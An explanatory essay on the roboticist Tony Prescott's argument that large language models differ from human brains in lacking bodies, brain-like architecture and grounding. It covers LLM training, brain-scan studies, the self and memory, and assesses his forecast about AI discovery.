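# Tony Prescott on how large language models differ from human minds and brains

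## Who Tony Prescott is and what he compares

Tony Prescott is Professor of Cognitive Robotics at the University of Sheffield. He studies minds by building parts of them into robots, and since 2023 he has drawn on that work to comment on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Prescott thinks LLMs share some principles with brains but lack a body, a brain-like organisation and a grasp of how words relate to the world.

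Prescott came to AI from psychology. According to AbeBooks' author page, *Tony Prescott*, he chose psychology at 16 after reading a biography of Carl Jung. The University of Sheffield's profile, *Professor Tony Prescott*, lists a master's degree in psychology from Edinburgh, another in applied AI from Aberdeen and a doctorate in machine learning from Sheffield. He later became a professor of psychology and then of computer science.

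Prescott and his collaborators have built several robots modelled on animals. Scratchbot and Shrewbot have whiskers and explore by touch, as rats and shrews do. MiRo-e is a small robot that broadly resembles a mammal. Prescott has also worked on memory for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that many laboratories use as a research platform.

Besides his work on robots, Prescott has spent decades modelling particular brain systems, especially the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select which action an animal takes. A rat that is both hungry and frightened, for example, cannot approach food and run away at the same time. In the account Prescott favours, the basal ganglia can block any voluntary movement, and they allow one action while blocking the competing ones.

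### Building a mind to understand it

Prescott and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics*, describe how this kind of research works. The researcher connects a computer model of a neural circuit to a robot body, which serves as a physical model of the animal's senses and muscles. Joining the two usually requires ordinary software that isn't meant to resemble a brain. The researcher then puts the robot in a real environment to see whether the circuit model produces sensible behaviour.

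Building a robot is useful because it exposes gaps in a theory. A written theory can be vague about how a signal from the eye ends up moving a limb, but if that step is missing from a robot, it does nothing or does the wrong thing. Prescott and Wilson even write that a working device can be "the most complete expression of a theory". The radio station CAI contrasted this approach with most robotics, where engineers want a machine to pick up an object or play chess and will use any method that works.

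MiRo is the simplest example of the approach. In his lecture *Control architecture in mammals and robots*, Prescott explained that the robot has three processors, which loosely correspond to the spinal cord, the midbrain and the cortex. Buyers were to assemble it from parts that came with a weekly magazine, starting with a "spinal" robot, then adding the midbrain processor and eventually the cortical one, which brought some learning, pattern recognition and navigation. In this layered architecture, newer control systems sit on top of older, simpler ones that still work by themselves. In *The “me” in the machine*, a 2015 article for New Scientist, Prescott proposed treating the human self in much the same way, by taking it apart and rebuilding the pieces one by one in the iCub.

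If such a robot behaves like a rat, the theory inside it is good enough to produce rat-like behaviour, but real rats may still do it differently. The joining software or the body may also explain some of the behaviour, since, as Prescott and Wilson point out, a well-chosen body can make control much easier. The method is better at showing that a theory is incomplete than at showing which of several complete theories is true.

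Prescott also co-founded two robotics companies, Consequential Robotics and Bettering Our Worlds (BOW), which is worth knowing because he argues that AI needs robots.

### His statements on chatbots and LLMs

His main public statements run from before the first LLMs to this year:

- January 2015: an article for The Conversation on chatbots, the Turing test and fears of AI, which the World Economic Forum republished (Prescott (2015), in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*).
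- May 2023: the Science Robotics paper with Stuart Wilson, a computational neuroscientist at Sheffield, on brain architecture and robots.
- November 2023: an interview on the podcast The Why? Curve, in an episode on whether AI could end humanity.
- 2024: a short book for general readers, *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on how far AI can resemble people.
- January 2026: an essay in the magazine Aeon, *The synthetic self* (2026), on whether an AI or a robot could have a self.

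The university also issued a press statement for the 2023 paper, titled *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition*, and another for the book, titled *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*. Many of his bluntest lines about ChatGPT come from these statements, but both mix his quoted words with the press office's own, so attribution needs some care. A sentence in the 2024 statement about LLMs not understanding meaning is outside the quotation marks, so its wording is the university's. Prescott himself said that ChatGPT and similar systems are not "real intelligence like we have as humans."

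In the book, Prescott borrows a point from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said that the field need not confine itself to methods found in biology. Prescott writes that people sometimes call AI that uses other methods "alien AI".

### How an LLM works

Before an LLM processes text, software splits it into tokens, usually one for a common word, though a rare word may take several. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, which then passes through dozens of layers of artificial neurons. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

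Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the", and the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.2, and everything else 0.2 between them. The text in the training set in fact continues with "mat". The usual measure of how badly the network did is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token:

loss = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51

Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. If the network afterwards gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.36. The loss would be zero at a probability of 1 and 4.6 at 0.01, so it is high when the network gives a very low probability to the word that actually comes next.

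The size of each adjustment depends on the prediction error, the difference between the network's prediction and the actual token. The network produces a raw score for each token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. "Mat" got a probability of 0.6 when it should have had 1, so the correction raises its score in proportion to the 0.4 difference. It also lowers the score for "floor" in proportion to 0.2, because "floor" got 0.2 and should have had 0. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to these errors and changes it slightly. The developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

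Thomas Serre of Brown University explained in Route Fifty's *How does ChatGPT differ from human intelligence?* (2023) that training a model to predict the next word requires no labeling, because the next word is already in the text. Earlier networks needed people to build databases and sort examples into categories by hand. Serre also linked the new way of training to predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its mistakes.

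To write an answer, the software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is finished.

A network with only this training is a poor chatbot. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further, first on examples of good conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Reinforcement learning has produced models that work through a problem at length before they answer. After this further training, a model still produces one token at a time, but its weights no longer reflect only which words tend to follow which in human writing.

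The chatbots of 2026 can now also use tools and take images as input. To use a tool, the model writes a command, other software runs the web search or program, and the result comes back to the model as more text. For images, another component turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers that the network can process together with those for words. In March 2023 the McGovern Institute (2023) described ChatGPT as a system that scours texts and reproduces the ways people use language. That was a fair short account then, but it leaves out much of what a current chatbot does, and some of Prescott's statements date from the same period.

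### What the weights hold and what the context window holds

An LLM holds information in two places, its weights and its context window. The weights contain what the model learned in training. They normally stay fixed while people use the chatbot, and they are the same for every user of that model. The context window contains the text the model can currently take into account: the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, any documents the user has added and any results from tools.

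When a chatbot names the capital of France, it draws on its weights. If you tell it that your sister's name is Ada and ask for the name ten minutes later, the answer comes from the context window. A new conversation starts without the name, because nothing you typed changed the weights. Many chatbots now seem to remember their users from one day to the next, but usually the software has saved a note ("the user's sister is Ada") and puts it back into the context window next time.

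The model can also do something like learning within its context window. If it is given a few words of an invented language with their plurals, it will often form the plural of the next word correctly, though its weights have not changed. A brain has no such clean division between fixed connections and current context, because the connections between a person's neurons change during a conversation.

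### Three questions in one

When people ask whether an LLM is "like a brain", they may be asking whether it behaves like a person, works like a brain, or has experiences as a person does. These questions can have different answers, and evidence that helps answer one may be nearly useless for another.

Behaviour is the easiest to test. In the 2015 article, Prescott discussed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a human judge cannot tell it from a person. He thought the test, if run properly, was a demanding measure of human-level intelligence, and noted that no program had ever won the US$25,000 prize for passing it. He was unimpressed by a chatbot that had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with imperfect English, because this made the test easier to pass. He also discussed Eliza, a 1960s program that passably imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in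 what people typed. Chatbots now routinely converse fluently on almost any topic, so the comparison of behaviour looks quite different than it did in 2015. But Prescott objected to how Eliza worked, and better conversation alone doesn't answer that objection.

LLMs and brains have broadly similar mechanisms, which Psychiatric Times (2026) describes as interconnected units that adapt in response to feedback, but they differ in detail. A researcher quoted in Tufts Now (2023) pointed out that signals in the cortex run constantly in both directions between layers, while models like ChatGPT have no feedback between layers. Each token an LLM writes does become input for the next, but signals only go forward within a single pass. Psychiatric Times also compares the brain's 20 watts with the thousands of watts that LLMs need. This large gap is weaker evidence of a difference in mechanism than it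 seems, because the same hardware serves many users at once and its power use shows little about how the model processes a sentence.

Prescott asks whether an LLM has the right cognitive architecture, meaning the right parts in the right arrangement, and does not require it to copy the brain neuron by neuron. In their 2023 paper, Prescott and Wilson concentrate on fairly abstract models that aim to match how a system behaves as a whole, and leave the detailed simulation of single cells mostly to others. An LLM could lack the right architecture and still outdo people at many tasks. But in the 2024 press statement, Prescott makes a testable prediction that scientific discovery and aspects of creativity and imagination will stay out of AI's reach until its architecture resembles the brain's.

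Experience is the hardest of the three to compare, because there is no agreed test for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who directs a centre for consciousness science at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*). If he is right, a machine could talk like a person, and even share much of the brain's organisation, without feeling anything. Prescott emphasises having a body, so his view is more compatible with robots having experiences. In the Aeon essay, he says it is "perhaps" reassuring that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, denies having a sense of self. He is right to hedge, because developers can train a chatbot to give either answer.

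## Language, prediction and meaning

Researchers can test Prescott's claims about language more directly than his claims about experience, because they can measure what people and models do with sentences and what happens in the brain while people read. He concedes quite a lot about language. In the 2023 University of Sheffield statement, he said ChatGPT and similar models had proved that a problem as hard as "learning the structure of human language" is solvable. In the university's *Professor Tony Prescott launches new book ‘The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence’*, he adds that the neural networks in today's AI "increasingly resemble those in our biological brains."

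The point about structure is a significant concession, because Noam Chomsky and many linguists after him argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from it, so they must be born with some knowledge of it. LLMs start with no such knowledge and learn to write grammatical sentences. This doesn't refute Chomsky about children, because LLMs train on far more language than any child could hear. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, argue that a model can offer plausible insights into human thinking only if it learns from no more text than a person could get through in a lifetime.

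Prescott's 2024 book covers these topics in two chapters. "Learning in neural networks" deals with brain-inspired networks and with language, which Prescott calls an "especially human capacity". Paulina Szymańska, who wrote the foreword to the book's Polish edition, says he follows the change from recurrent networks, which carry forward a memory of earlier words as they process text, to LLMs. The next chapter, "Towards artificial general intelligence", is about AI that would be as flexible as human intelligence. In it, Prescott asks whether AIs would understand the world better if they had robot bodies.

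Prescott denies that a model with this skill knows what its words are about. In its 2024 statement, the University of Sheffield summarised his view as being that LLMs understand how words relate to each other but not how they relate to the world. Philosophers call the missing connection grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to.

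### What text can teach about a cup

An LLM's training text contains the word "cup" millions of times, often near "tea", "handle" or "spill". The network learns from this to represent "cup" with a list of numbers close to its list for "mug". It also learns that cups hold liquid and that ceramic ones break on stone floors. A chatbot can therefore answer most questions about cups, including odd ones such as whether you could trap a wasp under a cup.

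A child who picks up the cup also learns how heavy it is, how hot it can get before it hurts, and how hard to grip it. The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* similarly argues that people's understanding of the term "paper sandwich wrapper" includes the wrapper's look, feel and weight.

One of the robot controllers that Prescott and Wilson review, called Mosaic, gives a more exact idea of what handling adds. Mosaic contains several pairs of small models. In each pair, a forward model predicts how the arm will move after a given command, and an inverse model works out which command would produce the movement the robot wants. Suppose one pair has learned to lift empty cups and another to lift full ones. When the arm starts to lift, each forward model makes a prediction, and the controller measures its prediction error, e. It then gives each pair a weight:

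weight = exp(−e² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how much an error reduces a pair's weight. With σ = 1, an error of 2 for the empty-cup pair gives a weight of 0.14, and an error of 0.5 for the full-cup pair gives 0.88. The controller divides each weight by their sum, so the full-cup pair supplies about 87% of the next command. Other senses can also shift these shares before the lift begins. Prescott and Wilson explain that if blue objects were the heaviest, seeing something blue would come to shift the shares towards a stronger lift. When researchers gave a simulated arm the wrong information about which object it was holding, it made sharp errors, much as a person does when lifting a milk carton that turns out to be empty.

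So the full-cup pair is wrong by a measurable amount if the cup is empty. An LLM can also be wrong about cups, but its basic training compares its guess with the next token, not with an actual cup. This is the best version of Prescott's claim that I can state without the word "understand", which people use to mean very different things.

Prescott and Wilson also describe an experiment in which Jun Tani and Stefano Nolfi moved a virtual robot through two rooms with different obstacles. One network learned to predict what the robot would sense next. A second, slower network learned to predict the output of the first, and it settled into a different state for each room, though nobody had labelled the rooms. Prescott and Wilson think this shows how discrete symbols can emerge from sensing and movement. Both this robot and the arm were simulated, so the experiments support the value of feedback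 from a world the system moves in, but they don't show that the world has to be physical.

### Prediction in brains and in LLMs

Like language models, brains predict words. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded the brain's electrical activity while people read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." They found a distinctive negative wave about 400 milliseconds after the odd word. Later work found that the wave is generally larger when the word is less predictable. Gina Kuperberg, the researcher Tufts Now interviewed, agrees that brains and chatbots both predict words but thinks they do so by quite different mechanisms.

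Some neuroscientists go much further and treat prediction as the single principle behind the whole brain, a theory known as predictive processing. Prescott and Wilson call the theory intriguing but conclude that future brain-based robots should combine several principles. In Prescott's view, an LLM could therefore share the brain's main method, prediction, and still lack most of what a brain does.

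LLMs have also become less like human readers as they have improved. People read a word more slowly when it is unexpected. Psychologists estimate this surprise as the negative logarithm of the word's probability, which is also the formula for an LLM's loss. A good model of human prediction should therefore predict where readers slow down. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that in the last few years LLMs have become better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting how quickly people read. They think this is because current LLMs predict words much better than people can. For example, an LLM that has learned an obscure surname from its training text may give the name a probability of 0.9, which makes the surprise about 0.1. For a reader who would have given it 0.01, the surprise is 4.6, so that reader slows down more than the LLM's figure predicts.

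### Comparing models with brain scans

The best-known evidence that language models resemble brains comes from Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard while their brain activity was recorded. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted the brain activity from the model's internal numbers, then tested it on material they had held back. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could predict only part of them. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports that the best models came close to that limit for sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

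Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of the match had simpler causes. Brain measurements taken close together in time tend to resemble each other, so if the held-back measurements come from moments right next to the ones used for fitting, a formula can predict them well without capturing anything about language. The 2021 scores are therefore probably too high, though the reanalysis doesn't rule out some likeness.

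Another difficulty with ordinary stories is that different meanings usually come with different words, so a model could match the brain just by registering which words appear. James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki designed their 2026 study in the journal eLife to avoid this problem. According to Dolan, they wrote 108 short sentences in six sets of 18. Some sentences in a set used almost the same words with the roles swapped, so that "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" became "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment." The sentences make 5,778 possible pairs, of which 918 are within a set.

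The team analysed data from 30 of the 39 participants, excluding the rest for moving their heads or failing attention checks. Participants read the sentences in a powerful 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The researchers then tested whether sentence pairs that produced similar brain activity were also similar according to different computer models. A model that averages the numbers for each word can't distinguish the two cameraman sentences. The team also tested five transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, and two models that explicitly recorded who did what to whom. The models that recorded these roles matched brain activity more closely.

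This is decent evidence that these transformers organise the meaning of a sentence differently from people, and it fits Prescott's view that the brain's organisation matters. But the five transformers included systems such as ERNIE 2.0 and SentBERT, which are much older than the chatbots of late 2026. The researchers also compared one list of numbers per sentence, and a network may well contain information that such a list doesn't clearly show. One of the two successful models used GPT-4 to label the roles in each sentence, so an LLM can evidently work out who brought whom to the equipment, even if the usual numerical summary of a sentence doesn't reflect this the way brain activity does.

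Neither study tests grounding, since both compare models with people who are taking in language. Mariya Toneva points out that engineers did not build these systems to explain the brain. Her paper *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers adjust an LLM to make its internal activity more like recorded brain activity. Brain-tuning could increase this similarity without connecting the model's words any better to the things they refer to, such as cups.

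### Whether text alone is enough

The Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield takes nearly the opposite view to Prescott. According to the description of a podcast interview with him, *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means*, AI learned to understand the world just by reading, which scientists had thought impossible. On this view, you don't need to see a cat to know what one is. Summerfield thinks AI does something genuinely like human reasoning, but he doesn't think this makes it human.

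The argument for this is that people write about a world with a stable structure, so a network that captured some of that structure would predict text better than one that only counted word pairs. Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found a small example of this. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity as if a piece had flipped, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. A list of moves describes an Othello game completely, whereas ordinary text leaves out a great deal about objects such as cups. Still, the experiment shows that a network trained only on symbols can learn more than which symbols go together.

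Prescott could accept all this and still say that the network's map of the board isn't about any real board. Harnad probably gives the best reply of this kind. In *Language writ large*, he flatly denies that ChatGPT understands, but he also says that nobody understands how it can do what it does. His position allows LLMs to be astonishingly capable without meaning anything by their words, but it also makes it hard to say what behaviour would ever count as evidence of understanding.

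Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to avoid this by separating several kinds of grounding. Only one, referential grounding, concerns whether a system's internal states are about things in the world. They take the conditions for it from philosophical theories of how one thing comes to represent another, and argue that at least some LLMs meet them. A text-only model has an indirect causal link to cups, through the people who saw cups and wrote about them. Further training can select some of the model's internal states because they lead to true answers. Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

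Elan Barenholtz takes an even more radical position, arguing that human language isn't grounded in the world either (*LLMs show language does not describe reality*). He thinks the success of LLMs shows that language generates its own continuations, in people as well as machines. I find this hard to reconcile with ordinary life. If someone asks for the blue cup and you bring the red one, your mistake is about the cup, not about which words usually follow which.

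Much of the dispute depends on how people define meaning. Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown University, says in Brain Inspired's *The Mind of a Language Model* that a text-only model can definitely learn meaning under some definitions and definitely can't under others. LLMs do well if knowing what "cup" means is drawing the right conclusions from sentences about cups, but text can't supply all of that knowledge if it includes recognising a cup or knowing how one feels. Connell and Lynott take a middle position, and warn researchers not to assume that a language model represents all of a word's meaning. Prescott's claim that LLMs grasp only how words relate to words is therefore too strong as a general statement, though it is right about part of what people know about cups.

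### Linking several AIs

According to the University of Sheffield's 2024 statement, Prescott thinks an LLM could gain this understanding if developers connected it to other AIs, such as a vision AI that produces art. Several AIs with different specialities would form one larger system, loosely like the parts of a brain. Developers would then put this system in a robot, where it could act and learn from the results.

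An image generator learns from pictures with captions, so it connects the word "cup" with a range of shapes. Most photographs show real things, so this links words to the world more directly than text alone does. But the training data leaves out weight and heat, and it depends on what people chose to photograph and how they described it, whereas a robot can examine a cup directly by picking it up.

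Developers have since adopted part of this plan. Most leading chatbots now accept images, but their makers often train one large network on words and pictures together rather than joining up specialist systems as Prescott suggested. The robot he has in mind is closer to one from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* describes a model that learns language together with vision, a sense of its own body's position, working memory and attention. Its makers say it learned to recombine what it knew in new ways without the vast datasets that LLMs require. This suggests that a body may let a system learn from less data, but it doesn't show that a system with plenty of data needs one.

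### The forecast about discovery

Prescott's boldest claim in the 2024 statement is that scientific discovery and parts of creativity and imagination "will remain beyond AI" until it has a brain-like architecture. The wording is his own, not the press office's. His forecast about discovery is easier to check than the one about imagination, and in 2026 AI systems made several major discoveries in mathematics and computer science.

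On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). They proved that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

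The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a cleaner case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that the exponent would always be at least some fixed fraction of n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a method whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

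These results count against the forecast as Prescott stated it. He said "scientific discovery" without limiting it to experiments. A defender could say that he meant empirical science, where you have to find out about the world and can't just reason from definitions, but it would be odd to leave out the solution of a central problem about fluids.

Thousands of LLM agents passing text to one another are organised more like a large company than a brain, whose parts differ in structure and learn in different ways. This weakens another defence of Prescott's forecast, that such agents, when given tools, already have the architecture he asked for. They do divide up the work, and a proof checker detects their mistakes, but if any group of cooperating programs counts as brain-like, the forecast rules out very little. The agents' lack of a body is no defence of the forecast either, because Prescott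 made discovery depend on the architecture and treated a body as a further requirement for AI to match human intelligence.

In *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial for Frontiers in Robotics and AI, Markose, Prescott, Northoff and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the "phenomenal success" of narrow, statistical AI. They contrast it with the long-held view that general intelligence must emulate the human brain, for which they cite Prescott's book. They write that many of the editors trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to stay alive in changing and often hostile conditions. The editorial doesn't revise the forecast, but it came out in January, eight months before the Navier–Stokes result.

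Prescott's doubts seem better supported on simple visual tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) put together 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

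That pattern is odd by human standards, since a system that can help settle a famous mathematical problem still misreads pictures that most people find easy. It fits Prescott's view that skill with language doesn't bring the rest of intelligence with it. However, the 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors on a single try. Combining language with vision, as these models already do, also hasn't been enough to make their vision reliable. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, describes a paper in which a team of neuroscientists suggest that models fail at easy tasks because they have no body. Better training on images might also fix many of these mistakes, and we can't decide between the two explanations using an exam that only tests models without bodies.

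## Body, brain architecture, memory and self

Prescott bases his argument that AI needs a body mostly on how animal brains are built, and much less on particular mistakes that chatbots make. His main source, a 2023 paper with Wilson, never mentions ChatGPT or LLMs. The University of Sheffield makes that comparison in its press statement, which lists two differences between brains and current AI. A brain is part of a body that senses the world and acts on it. Its subsystems are also arranged in a way that is similar in all vertebrates, from fish to humans, but absent from AI. The statement adds that AIs without bodies have no understanding or awareness of the world, a claim that goes beyond the paper.

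### A brain plan shared with fish

Prescott and Wilson write that every class of vertebrates, even jawless fish, has all the major parts of the brain, including some version of the cortex. These parts may learn in different ways. Their paper starts from Kenji Doya's proposal that the cerebellum learns by correcting its errors, the basal ganglia learn from reward, and the cortex finds patterns without needing error correction or reward.

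Eye movements show how these parts form a layered architecture. When something moves at the edge of your vision, signals from the eye reach the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that can turn your eyes towards the movement by itself. It is fast but inflexible. The frontal eye fields, in the cortex, can also direct your eyes, for instance along a shelf when you are looking for a particular book. They are slower but more flexible, and they work partly by changing what the colliculus does. Both systems connect to the basal ganglia, which hold back eye movements until one command wins.

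If the cortex is damaged, the colliculus can still move the eyes. Some people blinded by such damage look towards objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Damage to the lower system harms the higher one more than the reverse, because the higher one partly works through it. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described this one-way dependence in the 19th century. It distinguishes a layered architecture from a chain of command, in which lower levels act only on instructions from above.

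An LLM's layers are a different kind of thing, since none of them has senses or movements of its own.

### Evolution, development and more data

Prescott and Wilson think evolution and development matter because older systems help newer ones to learn, which they call scaffolding. From birth, the primate colliculus contains simple filters that detect faces. These supply the cortex with plenty of useful examples, from which it learns to recognise faces. The filters have also changed over evolutionary time to suit the cortex. Prescott and Wilson also point out that mice and humans, or infants and adults, may all follow the same principle of avoiding surprise, so the principle can't explain how their minds differ.

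This is why the two researchers, according to the university's statement, think disembodied AI is unlikely to resemble real brain processing, however large its networks and datasets become. More text gives an LLM more examples to learn from, but not a midbrain that works alone, a sense of where its limbs are, or an infancy in which easy skills prepare the way for hard ones.

That is convincing as a claim about resembling a brain, but less so as a claim about ability. Wilson predicted in the statement that the next breakthroughs in AI would come from copying more closely how brains develop and evolve, but the big mathematical results of 2026 came from LLM agents. The vertebrate plan also can't be what makes human intelligence special, since lampreys have it too. Octopuses are good at solving puzzles, even though their brains are organised very differently.

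One experiment described in the paper suggests that training can produce some of the right organisation. Yamashita and Tani trained a single, densely connected network to move a humanoid robot through sequences of actions, such as touching an object several times and then clapping. They set some of its artificial neurons to change quickly and others slowly, but didn't divide the network into modules. The fast neurons came to represent individual actions and the slow ones their order. When the researchers froze the connections of the fast neurons, the network could still learn new sequences.

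Engineers who want to copy the brain's architecture also lack a full specification of it. In *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics*, Prescott (2025) writes that how this layered architecture coordinates perception and action is still among the most challenging questions.

### Taking the self apart

In his Aeon essay, *The synthetic self*, Prescott applies the same approach to the self. He asks which separate abilities make up a sense of self, and looks for them in people with brain damage or mental illness and in young children. He rejects the idea of an inner observer behind the eyes, because that observer would need another observer inside it, and so on forever.

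Some people with damage to the right side of the brain, near the border of the temporal and parietal lobes, believe that one of their hands or limbs belongs to someone else. People with schizophrenia may feel that somebody else controls their actions or thoughts. Damage to the insula, a part of the cortex that processes signals from inside the body, can leave people feeling emotionally cut off from themselves. Damage elsewhere can weaken people's sense that they persist over time. Since people can lose one of these aspects of self while keeping others, the self probably has several parts.

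Children acquire the parts of the self at different ages. Newborns seem to distinguish their own bodies from everything else, and they soon notice when they have made something happen. Philosophers call this early sense of owning a body and causing actions the minimal self. The sense of being the same person from day to day develops much more gradually, and a child's sense of self may not resemble an adult's until the age of four or five. Prescott thinks other vertebrates probably have at least a minimal self, because it seems to depend on old parts of the brain that they share with us.

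Prescott concludes that having a physical body is a foundation of the human self. If that is true, he writes, a disembodied AI "could never have a sense of self similar to our own". He adds that "the bets may be off" for robots with bodies, even bodies quite unlike ours.

The evidence from these patients supports only part of this. Someone who disowns a hand still has the hand, but their brain no longer keeps track of it properly. Such cases show that a normal sense of self needs a model of the body, but not whether the body itself has to be physical.

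### How prediction separates self from world

Suppose a robot touches its own cheek. From the command it sent to its arm, it expects a touch of strength 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a touch of 0.8 arrives:

prediction error = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

Later, while the robot is still, somebody pats the same cheek equally hard. The robot predicted no touch, so the error is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Both touches produce the same sensor reading, but only the second leaves an error, so the robot can attribute it to the outside world. Newborns make a similar distinction. Rochat and Hespos found that a touch on the cheek makes a baby turn its head to feed, unless the baby touched its own cheek.

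The rule fails if the robot just predicts whatever usually comes next, because it will soon predict a clock's ticks without error even though it isn't causing them. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, describe a remedy by Lanillos and colleagues, whose robot also checks whether what it senses depends on what it does. The clock would fail this check, because it ticks whether or not the robot moves. *Building a robotic self* explains how the robot's reflection in a mirror passes. The robot learns how the reflection should change after each command, and uses the prediction error to estimate the probability that it made the movement itself.

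Another robot experiment found this kind of change without a separate component to judge who was moving. Idei and colleagues trained a network on a robot arm's joint angles and hand positions. Halfway through the test, they replaced the hand positions with ones from a different movement. The network had been damping its sensory prediction errors, but then began amplifying them. The researchers think something similar may explain why people can't tickle themselves.

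### The self–world experiment

In November 2026, Prescott and three colleagues published a more ambitious experiment, *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in volume 381 of Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B. They simulated a humanoid robot with 23 joints, lying on its back like a baby in a cot. Coloured boxes revolved in front of it like a mobile, against a black background. The robot moved its hands to a series of random positions, much as young infants wave their arms, while a camera in its head recorded 128-by-128-pixel images. The network also received the position and speed of each joint, which stood in for proprioception, our sense of where our limbs are.

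The network's first layer had to find the robot's body in these images, though nobody had labelled it. One pathway, for the self, produced a version of the image, and another, for the world, produced a second version. A mask, m, set how much each version contributed to each pixel:

pixel = m × self + (1 − m) × world

For example, if m is 0.9 at a pixel on the hand, and the two pathways give that pixel brightnesses of 0.7 and 0.1, the combined brightness is 0.64. Training made the combined image more like the camera image.

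The self pathway also had to reproduce the joint signals, which were often its main input during training. Because these signals contain information about the position of the arms but none about the mobile, the self pathway came to specialise in the body. The researchers switched off the world pathway for the first 10,000 rounds of training to give the self pathway a head start.

They then froze the first layer and trained a second one to predict, from a planned series of hand movements, how the body would move and look. Its predicted images of the body were still close to 90% accurate 100 time steps ahead, but its predictions of the joints began to become less accurate after about 20 steps.

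When the researchers left out the joint signals, the network couldn't properly separate the body from the mobile. When they left out the head start, the world pathway took over almost the whole picture. The most accurate version trained both layers together and let errors from the second adjust the first, which is closer to standard practice in AI. Training the layers in separate stages was therefore not necessary in this experiment, though it cut the number of calculations by about 98%. The experiment doesn't test whether layers are needed at all, since the joint version had the same two layers.

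The researchers also built part of the distinction between self and world into the network, giving it separate pathways for each and treating the joint signals as belonging to the self from the start. The network then learned which part of the picture also belonged to the self. Manneschi and colleagues suggest that the colliculus might do the first layer's job in young infants, and that a later-maturing part of the parietal cortex might do the second's. They say their model could provide the foundations for an unreflective sense of agency. That wording is fair, because sorting pixels correctly doesn't show that the robot feels anything.

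### Memory in people, chatbots and robots

A minimal self exists only in the present. In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) examine what a person or a robot would need in order to remember its own past. Semantic memory is memory for facts, such as that Paris is in France. Episodic memory in the full sense requires experiencing a remembered event as part of one's own life. Many animals can remember what happened, where and when, but nobody knows whether they experience events this way. Endel Tulving, who began the psychological study of episodic memory, quoted William James's remark that a remembered event must be "dated in my past".

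Prescott and Dominey propose that children have a simple sense of persisting through time from about 18 to 24 months, and that this is enough for episodic memory. From about the age of four, children can organise their memories into a life story.

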